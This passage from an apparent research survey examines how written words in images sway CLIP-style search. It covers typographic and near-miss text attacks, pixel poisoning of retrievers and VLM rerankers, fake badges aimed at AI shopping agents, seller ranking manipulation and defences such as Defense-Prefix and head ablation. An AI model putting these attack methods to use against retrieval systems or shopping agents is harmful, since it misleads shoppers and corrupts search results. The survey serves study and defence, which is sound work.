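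The problem may therefore lie in these titles or in how the experiment prepared them for SigLIP 2. Searching by the titles' text embeddings alone would help settle this, but Jenq and Shen don't report such a test. For now, SigLIP 2's results with printed titles are more informative than its results with text embeddings, because they depend only on the image encoder.

### From matching titles to typed queries

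Jenq and Shen's gains can't be read as the effect of visible words on a typed search, because they printed titles on both the query and the products. Let $\mathbf{v}_q$ and $\mathbf{v}_p$ be the embeddings of the plain query and product photographs, and let $\mathbf{u}_q$ and $\mathbf{u}_p$ be what the printed titles add. Leaving aside the division by the vectors' lengths, the similarity between the two titled photographs is

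$$(\mathbf{v}_q+\mathbf{u}_q)\cdot(\mathbf{v}_p+\mathbf{u}_p)=\mathbf{v}_q\cdot\mathbf{v}_p+\mathbf{v}_q\cdot\mathbf{u}_p+\mathbf{u}_q\cdot\mathbf{v}_p+\mathbf{u}_q\cdot\mathbf{u}_p$$

For a typed query with embedding $\mathbf{t}$, it is

$$\mathbf{t}\cdot(\mathbf{v}_p+\mathbf{u}_p)=\mathbf{t}\cdot\mathbf{v}_p+\mathbf{t}\cdot\mathbf{u}_p$$

The term $\mathbf{u}_q\cdot\mathbf{u}_p$ compares the writing on the query with the writing on the product, both encoded by the same image encoder. It may account for much of the gain, but a typed search has no such term. The closest term in a typed search is $\mathbf{t}\cdot\mathbf{u}_p$, which depends on how well the text encoder's embedding of a word matches the image encoder's. Printing the titles on the products but not on the queries would have removed $\mathbf{u}_q\cdot\mathbf{u}_p$.

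They do give one score that compares text with an image, as a typed search does. Printing the title on a photograph of Nike sneakers raised CLIP's similarity between the title and the photograph from 0.1328 to 0.1535. That gain of about 0.02 is smaller than the average of about 0.035 that Lin and colleagues attributed to matching words in web images. But it is a single example from a different version of CLIP, and a long title in small letters may be harder to read than the short words on many web images.

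Every printed title also matched its product, so even a wrong sneaker displayed its own name, and the text gave the model good evidence for telling products apart. A test for the shortcut would involve printing the right product's title on a wrong product and checking whether the wrong product then came first in a typed search. Jenq and Shen's results make such an error plausible but don't show how often it would happen.

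### Sellers' overlays

The text that sellers add to product photographs, such as a "sale" badge, often doesn't identify the product. In *Text-Guided Visual Representation Learning for Robust Multimodal E-Commerce Recommendation* (2026), Guo, Ma and colleagues from Tsinghua University and the Chinese retailer JD.com treat such overlays as noise. They say that many product images look like posters, with sale text, price tags, coupons and decorative borders, but they don't report what share of listings look like this.

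AI image generators could make such posters more common. *E-comIQ-ZH* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese e-commerce posters, includes instructions for generating product pictures that display 4 to 20 characters of newly written advertising text.

Guo and colleagues studied recommendation, in which a system starts from one product and looks for others that a shopper might want. If two unrelated products have the same red sale banner, their embeddings may become more alike. The researchers built a system called TGQ-Former to reduce this problem.

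TGQ-Former starts with a frozen Chinese version of CLIP, which turns each photograph into a set of patch vectors. A small network then collects information from the patches using two other sets of vectors. The first set comes from the product's title, brand and category, and directs attention towards parts of the picture that match them. The second set has three vectors that aren't tied to the product's text, so they can pick up details the text leaves out.

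The system next strengthens or weakens individual features in each set. For the set guided by the product's text, this depends partly on the CLIP similarity between the photograph and the title. A language model then combines the adjusted features with the text into a single embedding. A seller could probably also raise the CLIP similarity by printing the title on the photograph, so the system isn't designed to resist deliberate manipulation.

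The researchers trained it on about 3.5 million product pairs from a year of add-to-cart records. They then tested whether it could find a related product among 134,682 candidates. A related product appeared in the first 100 results for 69.13% of queries, up from 65.19% for NoteLLM-2, the strongest earlier system in the comparison. The share of queries with a related product ranked first rose only from 8.19% to 8.44%.

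Most of the improvement came from using the product's text to guide attention. Replacing the freely learned vectors with text-guided ones raised the top-100 figure from 65.19% to 67.45%, and using both kinds raised it to 68.11%. Adjusting the features and penalizing duplicated information during training added about one more point.

In their abstract, Guo and colleagues report an average gain of 6.04% over NoteLLM-2, but that is the relative gain with one of three language models. With the other two, the top-100 figure rose by only 0.28 and 0.38 points, a relative gain of about half a per cent, so the benefit depends heavily on the rest of the system. They report no live test with shoppers.

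Experiments by Guo and colleagues also suggest that overlays do less harm here than the description of cluttered posters might imply. Sellers often put badges and banners near the edges, so they tried cropping the photographs to a central square. Keeping 90% of the shorter side changed NoteLLM-2's top-100 figure from 65.19% to 65.26%, and keeping 80% gave 65.22%. They argue that cropping also removes useful context, but the overlays may simply have caused few errors to begin with.

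A more controlled test used Amazon photographs of clothes, shoes and jewellery, mostly on plain backgrounds. The researchers added badges, corner banners and bars with phrases such as "SALE" and "Free Shipping", and replaced some of the backgrounds. The last two columns show how often the right product was among the first 20 results.

| Condition | Images with overlays | Backgrounds replaced | NoteLLM-2 | TGQ-Former |
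|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | None | 57.12% | 57.18% |
| Light | 40%, one each | None | 56.76% | 57.03% |
| Medium | 70%, up to three each | 50% | 56.05% | 56.48% |
| Heavy | 90%, up to five each | 80% | 55.37% | 56.04% |

Only the light condition isolates the effect of overlays, because the other two also changed backgrounds. It added overlays to 40% of images, so about 64% of matching pairs would include at least one image with an overlay. Yet NoteLLM-2 lost only 0.36 points and TGQ-Former 0.15. The overlays also included bright shapes, so the words may account for only part of these small losses.

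Both systems had each product's title, brand and category as well as its picture, which probably limited the damage. A search engine that uses only image embeddings doesn't have that protection. "Free Shipping" has nothing to do with most typed queries, so it would rarely move a wrong product up the results. But another of the added badges reads "TOP", which might slightly raise a pair of trousers in a search for "top". Guo and colleagues didn't test typed queries.

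### Reports from large shopping and image services

Amazon, Pinterest and Target have published reports on search systems that combine pictures with text, but none of the reports separately measures the effect of text inside the images.

In *Bringing Multimodality to Amazon Visual Search System*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) report a related problem in searches that start with a photograph. Small visual patterns could mislead models trained only to match pictures, which might, for instance, return a zebra-print mouse pad for zebra-print trousers. Training on product text as well reduced such errors. In a live test, it raised the share of results that shoppers clicked by 4.95% relative to the old system. Printed words might cause similar mistakes, since they are also small visual patterns, but the paper doesn't examine this. Searches that combined a picture with typed text still did poorly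 when exact wording mattered, as with sizes and part numbers.

*Demystifying Core Ranking in Pinterest Image Search* (2018) lists text extracted from the picture as one source of the words attached to each Pin (an image saved on Pinterest). *PinCLIP* (2026), which covers a newer embedding model, describes a collection of about 890 million images. The developers filtered it by removing image-text pairs that scored low on OpenAI's CLIP. As with LAION, this kind of filter may favour images that display words from their paired text. *PinCLIP* also notes that about 30% of Pins have missing, noisy or irrelevant titles or descriptions, so the picture sometimes has to supply most of the information.

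Target's system is the closest to ordinary typed search. *Beyond Text* (Zhang, Xu and Li, 2026) describes an index of about 8 million products in which each embedding combines a title with a photograph. The researchers started from CLIP and trained it on Target's search logs. Adding photographs to titles improved the ranking at the first position by 4.86% on a measure based on clicks, cart additions and purchases, and by 2.36% on human relevance ratings. Searches that named a brand benefited less than searches that named a colour or material, which the paper attributes to brand names already appearing in titles.

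In one example, the version that used only titles returned Instant Pot cookbooks for the query "instant pot", while the version with photographs returned the cookers. The cookbooks' covers presumably display the words "Instant Pot" too, so a strong bias toward images containing the query words could have kept the cookbooks at the top, but it evidently didn't in this case.

That is encouraging, but Zhang and colleagues chose the example from searches in which photographs had helped. The cookers probably have the brand name on them as well, and the model was trained on what shoppers clicked and bought. An unmodified CLIP searching only photographs might still put the cookbooks first.

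## Manipulating rankings with overlaid words

A seller could print a popular query across a product photograph to move it up the search results. A publisher who earns money from visits could do the same with the pictures on a web page. Experiments show that visible writing can mislead CLIP-style models, but nearly all of these experiments test classification. The experiments that attack search rankings alter pixels instead of adding words.

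### What the seller controls

In *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2025) study sellers who can edit only the images and text of their own listings and can't see inside the AI agent that chooses between products. *C3H* (2026) describes a similar seller with one item to promote, and notes that large marketplaces normally allow this kind of editing.

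Adding a word takes less skill than Jiang and colleagues' attack, which makes imperceptible changes that carry over from CLIP to other models. The seller needs only an image editor and a guess at what shoppers type, which is easy for a product like running shoes.

But the seller can't see how much the word adds to the picture's score or how far that score is below those of competing pictures. Searching for the product before and after adding the word gives a rough idea, but other listings on a live site change at the same time, so a move of a few places may have nothing to do with the word.

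Shoppers see the altered picture too. *SCI-Defense* (2026), which covers manipulated product text, notes that attackers prefer fluent wording because customers read the same listing. A stray word across a photograph looks at least as odd as a clumsy sentence, but an overlay can be less obvious. Iranmanesh and Liu describe SceneTAP, an attack in which a language model plans text that looks natural in the scene. The attack still misled leading vision-language models.

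Some false overlays don't rely on the query-word shortcut. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) put invented bestseller badges on a picture of a 15-pack of Diet Pepsi, then asked a shopping agent built on GPT-5 to choose between three pack sizes. The badges don't make the picture a better match for "Diet Pepsi". They are aimed at an agent that considers how popular a product seems, which a cosine score doesn't measure.

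### How it differs from keyword stuffing

Amazon describes keyword stuffing as repeating or overusing keywords to help a product rank in search results. Web publishers have long done the same with their pages, sometimes in text that visitors couldn't see. Overlaying a query on a picture has the same purpose, but a seller can fit only a limited amount of information into an embedding.

A text index records each word separately, so a page with a hundred unrelated keywords can match a search for any of them. CLIP gives the whole picture one vector, and the words have to share it. Suppose $k$ unrelated words each add a component $\mathbf{u}_i$ to the vector, all the same length and perpendicular to one another, and the rest of the picture adds nothing. If the query embedding $\mathbf{t}$ has length one and matches only the first word, the similarity score is

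$$\frac{\mathbf{t}\cdot(\mathbf{u}_1+\dots+\mathbf{u}_k)}{\lVert\mathbf{u}_1+\dots+\mathbf{u}_k\rVert}=\frac{\mathbf{t}\cdot\mathbf{u}_1}{\sqrt{k}\,\lVert\mathbf{u}_1\rVert}$$

An image overlaid with four words would score half as high for each word as an image overlaid with that word alone. The real loss is probably smaller, because CLIP's image vectors have a lot in common whatever the pictures show. But fitting in more words requires smaller letters, which the encoder may not be able to read. An overlay is therefore more useful to a seller who wants to rank for one valuable query than to one who wants to appear in every search.

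Hiding the words is also harder than on a web page, which can contain text that the browser never displays. The encoder can only detect lettering that is in the picture.

### Different words on many pictures

A seller might add the same word to hundreds of pictures, but a moderator who kept seeing it would probably become suspicious. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, by Wang, Zhao and Larson, examines what happens when an attacker uses each word only once. They imagine a gatekeeper, human or automatic, that checks incoming images but can't reject every image with writing, because writing is common and often useful.

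The experiment tested classification. Wang and colleagues took 579 ImageNet photographs that OpenCLIP had labelled correctly and 579 one-word category names. They paired each photograph with a different wrong name, wrote the name on it in eight places, and checked whether OpenCLIP's label changed. They repeated this with five sets of photographs.

Pairing each photograph with the unused word whose embedding was most similar to the photograph's raised the success rate by 21% over random pairing. Pairing the words that worked best on average with the photographs for which OpenCLIP's confidence was highest did little better than chance.

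Some of the similar pairs make sense to a person, such as a dragonfly with "lycaenid", a kind of butterfly, and a baseball with "ballplayer". Pairing a pizza with "sidewinder", a kind of snake, seems to be a quirk of the model. Letting words recur up to ten times made the attack more successful, so avoiding repetition makes it somewhat weaker.

Wang and colleagues then tested words chosen with CLIP on InstructBLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures. It had to choose between the correct name and the written one. Its accuracy fell from 63% to 39% with similar words, and from 62% to 49% with random ones. So an attacker can choose words using one model and use them against another. But the test wasn't demanding, because InstructBLIP's image encoder is much like CLIP's and its initial accuracy was only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

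The similarity result suggests that sellers of near substitutes could gain most in a search by adding a word to their photographs. A photograph of a viola already scores fairly well for "violin", so the written word doesn't have to raise its score as much as it would for a photograph of a shoe. These sellers also have the strongest motive, because a shopper who wants a violin might conceivably buy a viola but not a shoe. A moderator would also find it harder to object to the word, since a viola seller could claim that the product suits violin players.

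The comparison with search is limited, however, because Wang and colleagues could choose whichever word suited each photograph, while a seller who wants violin shoppers has to use "violin" or something close to it. Repetition would also look less suspicious in a shop, where dozens of honest sellers may display the same word.

### Misspelled words and logos

The writing doesn't have to match the target exactly. Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025), in *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, looked for other marks that push a model towards a particular answer. These marks, which they call artifacts, include words that nearly match the target and logos with or without writing.

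They collected about 87,000 artifacts from the web images in CC12M and discarded any text that matched a category name. They pasted the rest onto a few photographs from each category, kept the artifacts that most often produced a chosen wrong answer, and tested those on new photographs. Each artifact was a tenth of the image's size.

Pasting something onto a photograph can cause an error just by covering part of it. To rule this out, Qraitem and colleagues counted only photographs that the model still classified correctly when a blank patch covered the same area. With $N$ such photographs, the attack success rate is

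$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\text{the model gives the chosen wrong answer for photograph } i\right]$$

The tasks were to identify a person's gender or age group, whether they were smiling, the model of an aircraft, and the country where a photograph was taken. Single types of artifact succeeded up to 90% of the time, and combinations of text and graphics came close to 100% in some cases. Text worked best, followed by logos with writing and then logos without. The misspelling "senors" shifted predictions for faces towards "senior", and red-and-white designs shifted predictions for scenes towards "Japan".

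OpenAI's CLIP was the most vulnerable model, while SigLIP and LLaVA were somewhat less vulnerable. Larger CLIP models were more susceptible to text than smaller ones. Artifacts chosen using one model usually worked on others too. The success rate fell most when the new model was SigLIP, but it remained substantial.

These rates are for the most effective of many thousands of candidates, so an ordinary logo would have much less effect. Some tasks also had as few as two possible answers, "male" and "female", so an artifact had to overcome only one alternative, far fewer than in most searches. Still, the results make it likely that adding a misspelled query or a familiar logo to a picture can raise its score, and a check for the query's exact words would miss both.

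### Changing pixels instead of adding words

An attacker who has a copy of the model can do something more precise. The model's calculations show how a small change to each pixel would affect the similarity score. The attacker nudges all the pixels in the helpful direction and repeats this many times, keeping the total change to each one below a limit $\epsilon$:

$$\max_{\boldsymbol{\delta}}\ \cos\!\big(f(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\delta}),\,\mathbf{c}\big)\qquad\text{with } |\delta_i|\le\epsilon$$

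Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the original picture, $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is the change, $f$ is the image encoder and $\mathbf{c}$ is the embedding the attacker wants to approach.

In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) measured this attack in text-to-image search. They set $\mathbf{c}$ to the average embedding of 100 COCO captions and limited each change to about 6% of the brightness range. They added one altered picture to a gallery of 5,000 and searched it with 25,000 captions. With an OpenCLIP vision transformer, the altered picture came first for 84.4% of the captions on average.

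Recall@1 for the correct images fell from 48.5% to 11.3%, but Recall@10 fell only from 81.1% to 79.9%. A single added image can rank first in thousands of searches while moving each correct image down only one position.

One picture can match so many captions because CLIP-style models place text embeddings close together. The reported figures are for ImageBind, another model that embeds text and images in one space. The average caption embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.454 with individual captions, while photographs average 0.311 with their own captions. The altered picture reached 0.392, so it was closer to a typical caption than the caption's own photograph was. Ordinary lettering is unlikely to match so many captions, because adding the word "violin" brings a picture closer to searches for violins but not to other searches.

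A seller would probably care more about ranking well for a single topic. When Zhang and colleagues aimed pictures at captions containing one chosen word, the pictures ranked first for 28.6% of those captions and in the top ten for 61.7%. They reached the top ten for only 0.7% of captions overall. This is the closest measured equivalent to a seller promoting a product for one keyword, although the pictures don't contain the written keyword.

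The success of such attacks depends heavily on which model the search engine uses. Pictures prepared on other models came first for about 76% of captions when the search used ImageBind or the OpenCLIP transformer, but for at most 0.2% with two other models. ImageBind and the OpenCLIP transformer also had almost identical scores on the clean gallery, so their encoders may be closely related. Without a substitute model, the researchers adjusted the picture by trial and error, using up to 100,000 requests to the target model, but it came first for at most 5% of captions.

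In *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks*, Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues (2025) attacked two systems that search pictures of pages, DSE and ColPali. They altered a screenshot of an irrelevant Wikipedia page and added it to a collection of about 1.2 million. With DSE, the altered screenshot reached the top ten for 41.9% of new queries and ranked first for 11.8%. With ColPali, it reached the top ten for 26.4% and ranked first for 10.3%.

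Those figures come from changes that people could easily see. When Zhuang and colleagues kept the changes small, none of their methods worked well on a broad range of new queries. Barely visible changes did put a test page in the top five every time when the attackers targeted small groups of similar queries they knew in advance. This is closer to what a seller wants. A phone maker, for example, might care only about searches such as "best budget smartphone" and needs a page that customers can still read.

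Some shops could pass the first search results to a reranker, a slower model that reorders them. Du, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Generative Engine Optimization*, attacked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model that ranked lists of ten Amazon products from their pictures and descriptions. They tried to promote each product in turn.

| What the attacker changed | Average rise in a list of ten |
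|---|---|
| Text only | 0.73 places |
| Picture only | 1.30 places |
| Text and picture together | 2.25 places |
| Text and picture, improved by commercial AI tools | 0.30 places |

Products start in position 5.5 on average, so moving every product to the top would raise them by an average of 4.5 places. The combined attack achieved half of that. The last row is the closest to the situation of an ordinary seller, who can ask an AI tool for a more appealing listing but has no access to the ranker. Those changes made almost no difference to the ranking. However, the tools weren't told to add query words to the picture, so the result doesn't rule out an effect from overlays.

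Du and colleagues also found that some products rose far in the rankings only when the changes to their pictures were obvious. Allowing larger changes increased the average rise to 2.72 places but clearly distorted the pictures.

The attacks differ most in what the attacker needs and what shoppers would notice:

| Attack | Access needed | Visible to shoppers | Effect on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
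| Overlaid words (Wang and colleagues) | None, or a public model to choose the words | Yes | Also misled InstructBLIP |
| Near-miss words and logos (Qraitem and colleagues) | A model to test them on | Yes, though they may pass for branding | Usually strong, weaker on SigLIP |
| Altered photographs (Zhang and colleagues) | A copy of the model or a close relative | Barely | Strong on two models, almost none on two |
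| Altered screenshots (Zhuang and colleagues) | A copy of the model | Barely for a few known queries, clearly for many | Not tested |
| Altered product listings (Du and colleagues) | A copy of the model | Varies by product | Not tested |

Overlaying words is the crudest of these methods, but the easiest to try against a search engine whose model is unknown. It exploits an association that many models learned from similar web captions, so it doesn't depend on the exact weights of one encoder.

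Pixel changes can sometimes mislead closed systems too. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) altered a picture of a candy watch so that its embedding resembled an Apple Watch's, then placed it in a screenshot of Amazon results for "smart watch". ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser assistant, recommended the candy watch as "more premium" than its competitors. Atlas was choosing from results Amazon had already ranked, so the experiment didn't test whether the picture could rise in Amazon's own ranking.

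### Why a live shop is harder to manipulate

In *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* (2021), Zhou, Wang and colleagues changed rankings in two live services that find products or images similar to an uploaded picture, JD SnapShop and Bing Visual Search. They slightly altered the uploaded picture, rather than the pictures being ranked, and tried to rearrange the first five results into a randomly chosen order. With 100 requests per attempt, they got about 70% of the pairs of results into the chosen order on JD SnapShop and 73% on Bing, compared with about 50% by chance. When they tried to rearrange 25 results, they did little or no better than chance.

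Small changes to a picture can evidently affect live systems. But a seller controls the product photograph, not the picture a shopper uploads, and a typed query has no picture to alter.

Typed product searches also use much more than the photograph. Amazon tells sellers that its search matches queries against titles, bullet points and search terms that shoppers don't see. If a search engine averaged the picture's score and the title's score, an overlay that raised the picture's score by 0.03 would raise the combined score by only 0.015. Reviews, sales and advertising can also affect rankings, and adding a word to a picture doesn't directly change any of them.

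It may even make some of them worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an overlay raises the number of shoppers who see a product from 1,000 to 2,000, but the ugly or misleading picture lowers the share who click from 4% to 1.5%. Clicks fall from 40 to 30. If the engine also learns from clicks, the product will then fall in the rankings. A publisher paid per view has less to lose, because a picture can earn money even if it disappoints the viewer.

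The most exposed search engines are therefore those that accept pictures from strangers and rank them mainly by image similarity. A museum's archive may rank that way, but outsiders can't add pictures to it and would gain little if they could. Sellers on large marketplaces have a strong motive to manipulate rankings, but these sites have more information to rank by and can remove listings that break their rules. Small marketplaces and stock-photo sites that use an unmodified CLIP model may give uploaders a motive but lack those protections.

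*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) studies merchants who alter product images so that shopping agents buy items outside the user's requirements. It assumes that the attacker also knows the layout of the page, and presents this setup as a controlled test rather than a claim about live shops in general.

### Signs of real use

No one appears to have documented raising a picture's rank in a live embedding-based search by writing the query on it. The nearest thing is advice passed between sellers. In July 2025, the Billion Dollar Sellers newsletter *Does this Amazon Rufus image hack work?* suggested that keywords placed in product images might influence Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, but it called the idea "not a 100% proven theory" and gave no test results. *The Truth About Amazon Rufus AI*, from My Amazon Guy, an agency that works for Amazon sellers, also describes Rufus's effect on rankings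 as unproven.

The newsletter claims that similar tricks once worked on Google, and on TikTok until it changed its OCR. Even if that is true, it wouldn't be evidence of the query-word shortcut, because a service that transcribes the words in a picture and searches the transcript is matching text on purpose. A seller who exploits it is doing ordinary keyword stuffing by putting the keywords in the image.

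The advice shows that some sellers are interested in trying. The classification results and the pixel attacks suggest that it could work on a search engine that ranks by embeddings, but this is still an inference. Successful manipulation could also go unnoticed, because shops rarely publish ranking data and a seller who found a working trick would have little reason to report it.

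## Changing the model so that it reads less

Researchers have tried to make CLIP less sensitive to writing in images by changing its finished embeddings, the query, the training data or the attention heads that carry text. The first three methods date from 2022 and 2023. Researchers still compare new methods with one of these, Defense-Prefix, but newer work mostly switches off attention heads. Nearly all the tests use classification, and only one of the four original papers reports a test of searching for ordinary photographs with typed text.

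### Removing the spelling from stored embeddings

Materzyńska and colleagues proposed the oldest of the four methods, a "forget to spell" matrix $W$. A search engine could apply $W$ to its stored image vectors without running the image encoder again.

The engine could even leave its index as it is, because

$$(W\mathbf{t})\cdot(W\mathbf{v})=(W^{\mathsf T}W\mathbf{t})\cdot\mathbf{v}$$

The search system would transform only the query, compare the result with the original image vectors, and divide each score by $\lVert W\mathbf{v}\rVert$, which requires storing one extra number per image. The teacher and the designer could then use the same index, with the matrix applied only to the teacher's searches.

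Materzyńska and colleagues found that the matrix raised CLIP's accuracy on photographs with misleading notes from 49.4% to 77.2%. They also isolated the match between written and typed words that causes the query-word shortcut. They wrote a random word on each of many photographs and had CLIP pick that word from about 20,000 typed ones. CLIP was right for 62.57% of real words without the matrix and only 0.18% with it. The matrix also raised CLIP's accuracy at matching the same photographs to their clean originals, from 89.97% to 97.84%. Both of these searches start from an image, so neither shows how the matrix would reorder photographs for a typed query.

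The matrix makes CLIP much less accurate on ordinary pictures. Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, tested it on ten classification datasets, and average accuracy fell from 61.55% to 49.50%. On photographs of car models, accuracy fell from 58.72% to 40.33%. When the car photographs also had misleading words on them, CLIP did worse with the matrix (15.79%) than without it (21.02%). Materzyńska and colleagues trained the matrix on ImageNet, so it may discard details that ImageNet's categories don't require. A shop selling many similar products would probably notice the drop in accuracy.

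### Adding a learned token to the query

Azuma and Matsui's Defense-Prefix adds one learned word vector, the DP token, in front of the name of the thing, so that "a photo of a dog" becomes "a photo of a DP dog". It leaves both encoders and all stored image embeddings unchanged.

To train the token, they took photographs from 100 ImageNet categories and made a copy of each with a wrong category name written on it. They then adjusted the token to reduce

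$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{defence}}+3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{identity}}$$

The first term is small when CLIP still identifies the object in the labelled copy using category names that include the token. The second is small when adding the token doesn't change CLIP's probabilities for the original photograph. Removing the second term lowered average accuracy on ordinary photographs from 60.91% to 55.43%.

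The table compares the token with two earlier methods on CLIP ViT-B/32. PAINT fine-tunes the image encoder on photographs with misleading words and then blends the new weights with the original ones, so a search engine using PAINT would have to re-encode its whole gallery.

| Method | Ordinary photographs | Photographs with digitally added words | Real objects with misleading labels |
|---|---|---|---|
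| Unmodified CLIP | 61.55% | 34.59% | 46.82% |
| "Forget to spell" matrix | 49.50% | 37.44% | 63.61% |
| PAINT | 59.63% | 49.93% | 55.00% |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.91% | 44.20% | 64.52% |

Defense-Prefix would be the easiest of these to add to a search engine. The engine could insert the token only when somebody wants pictures of the thing rather than the word, without changing the index.

The best position for the token is less obvious in a free-form query. For "an elderly man playing a violin outside a railway station", a misleading picture might contain the written word "violin", "man" or "station". Azuma and Matsui tried other positions, but only in short sentences built around a category name. With the token at the start of the sentence, accuracy on real objects with misleading labels was 63.11%, almost as high as with the token directly before the name. With the token at the end, it was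 55.69%. The difference is probably because CLIP's text encoder processes each word using only the words before it. Putting the token at the start of a long query therefore seems worth trying, but the training never included such queries.

The training also compared different names for one picture, as classification does. It taught CLIP to score "DP dog" higher than "DP mouse" for a picture of a dog wearing a tag that reads "mouse". It didn't directly teach CLIP to score that picture below photographs of mice when the query is "DP mouse".

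One of Azuma and Matsui's experiments comes a little closer to search. They used the token with RegionCLIP, a model that finds and names objects within a photograph, and wrote misleading words on the objects in COCO pictures. When they gave RegionCLIP the objects' locations, the words lowered its average precision from 65.5 to 25.0, and the token raised it to 41.0. When RegionCLIP had to find the objects itself, the words lowered the score from 29.6 to 11.0, and the token raised it only to 14.4. Average precision is calculated by ranking objects from all the pictures by how confidently the model gives them a certain name. That resembles a ranked search, although the confidence still depends on the competing names.

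### Training on pictures without writing

In *Less is More* (2023), Cao, Zhang and colleagues at Apple changed the training data instead. They ran a text detector over the images in 1.1 billion image-text pairs and found writing in about 40% of them. They trained one CLIP model after discarding those pairs and another after blurring the writing. They also trained two control models on unaltered pairs. All four models had the same number of training steps.

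To test them, the researchers wrote a misleading category name on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. They chose the category that OpenAI's CLIP was most likely to confuse with the right one, which makes the test hard.

| Training pairs | ImageNet | ImageNet with misleading words | COCO text-to-image retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1.1 billion | 68.66% | 35.73% | 41.34% |
| 0.7 billion chosen at random | 68.18% | 35.72% | 41.31% |
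| 0.7 billion with no writing detected | 70.77% | 68.78% | 42.54% |
| All 1.1 billion, with writing blurred | 68.34% | 45.78% | 41.48% |

A misleading word lowers the score of the model in the third row by only two percentage points, compared with 33 for the model trained on all the data. The second row shows that the smaller drop is not due to the smaller amount of training data.

The last column gives results for real text-to-image search on COCO, which improved by 1.2 points when pictures with writing were discarded. COCO hardly tests the query-word shortcut, so this mainly shows that the method doesn't harm ordinary search.

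Blurring helped much less than discarding, possibly because the detector missed some words. If it found one line of text on a poster and missed another, discarding removed the whole poster, while blurring left the second line readable, and the caption might repeat that line.

This method takes the most computation of the four because it requires training a new model from scratch and then encoding the search engine's whole gallery again. The gain on ordinary pictures may also shrink as models grow. With the larger ViT-L/14, discarding pictures with writing raised plain ImageNet accuracy only from 75.99% to 76.29%, although accuracy on pictures with misleading words still rose from 41.50% to 74.55%.

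### Switching off the heads that carry text

Hufe and colleagues switch off attention heads, which requires no retraining but gives a less complete result. Their method, Dyslexify, does not change the text encoder, but the search engine must encode every gallery image again.

With all the training photographs, the search for heads took about an hour on one powerful graphics processor for ViT-B and six and a half hours for ViT-L. Smaller samples gave nearly the same heads. On RTA-100, a collection of 1,000 pictures with misleading labels that Azuma and Matsui assembled, accuracy rose from 56.3% to 68.3% for ViT-B and from 61.0% to 72.9% for the largest model. Accuracy on ordinary pictures usually fell by less than one percentage point. The exceptions were both with ViT-L, which lost 1.74 points on aircraft models and 1.17 on food.

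Two papers from 2026 refine the method. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack*, Liu and colleagues find the heads in under a minute for each model by testing many random directions in each head's output. Switching those heads off raised average accuracy on RTA-100 from 55.1% to 71.7% across five models. In *Label-Free Localization*, Liu and colleagues also try switching heads off only when they are unusually active. For each chosen head, they measure the size $\varphi$ of its contribution on pictures without text, which gives a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. They then switch the head off for a new picture only if

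$$\frac{\varphi-\mu}{\sigma}>\theta$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold that they set separately for each model.

| Method, averaged over five OpenCLIP models | Ordinary photographs | RTA-100 | Photographs with words added by an AI image editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 81.5% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| Liu and colleagues, heads always off | 80.5% | 69.9% | 75.3% |
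| Liu and colleagues, heads off only when unusually active | 81.4% | 67.7% | 74.8% |

The conditional version keeps most of the benefit and loses almost nothing on ordinary photographs, but it could cause a new problem in search. The engine would rank some pictures using embeddings from the original network and others using embeddings from the altered one, and scores from the two may differ slightly for reasons unrelated to the query. A consistent difference of 0.01 could decide which pictures reach the first page. Such a difference matters little in classification, which only compares scores for the same picture.

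Even when the heads are turned off for every picture, the rankings will change. Accuracy drops by less than a point on average, but individual photographs may move up or down by more than that suggests. An engine should also finish re-encoding the whole gallery before it switches over, since old and new embeddings may not be comparable.

These tests may overstate the benefit against pictures of bare words, because every test picture also shows an object. Take two invented embeddings, each made up of a visual part and a spelling part at right angles to it. For the shoe labelled "violin", the parts have lengths 0.9 and 0.4. For the bare word, they have lengths 0.3 and 0.9. Suppose that switching off the heads removes three quarters of the spelling part. What matters for the cosine is the spelling part's length divided by the length of the whole vector:

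| Image | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shoe labelled "violin" | $0.4/\sqrt{0.9^2+0.4^2}\approx 0.41$ | $0.1/\sqrt{0.9^2+0.1^2}\approx 0.11$ |
| Bare word "violin" | $0.9/\sqrt{0.3^2+0.9^2}\approx 0.95$ | $0.225/\sqrt{0.3^2+0.225^2}\approx 0.60$ |

The shoe loses nearly three quarters of its match with the spelling of the query, but the bare word loses only a little more than a third, because its picture contains little else. Real embeddings are more alike than these are, so the difference would be smaller. Still, Hufe and colleagues' largest altered model identified more than half of the cropped words in their reading test, which fits the idea that a picture of a bare word would keep some of its advantage.

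A much simpler method did better than Dyslexify in Hufe and colleagues' own comparison. They located the writing with OCR software, blurred it, and gave the picture to an unmodified CLIP. On ImageNet photographs with misleading words, blurring gave higher accuracy than switching off heads in all five models (79.56% against 68.76% in one of them), and it changed accuracy on ordinary photographs by at most 0.3 points. They object that the blurring has to run every time the model processes a picture, but this matters less in search, where the engine encodes each gallery image only once.

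### What a model loses when it can't read

A search engine that can't read text in images will do badly when somebody types a brand, a book title or the words on a label. Hufe and colleagues advise against using their altered models where recognising text is useful. In their harder reading test, which had a longer list of possible words, the alteration cut ViT-L's accuracy from about 36% to 15%. Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that their model will miss the title in a picture of a book.

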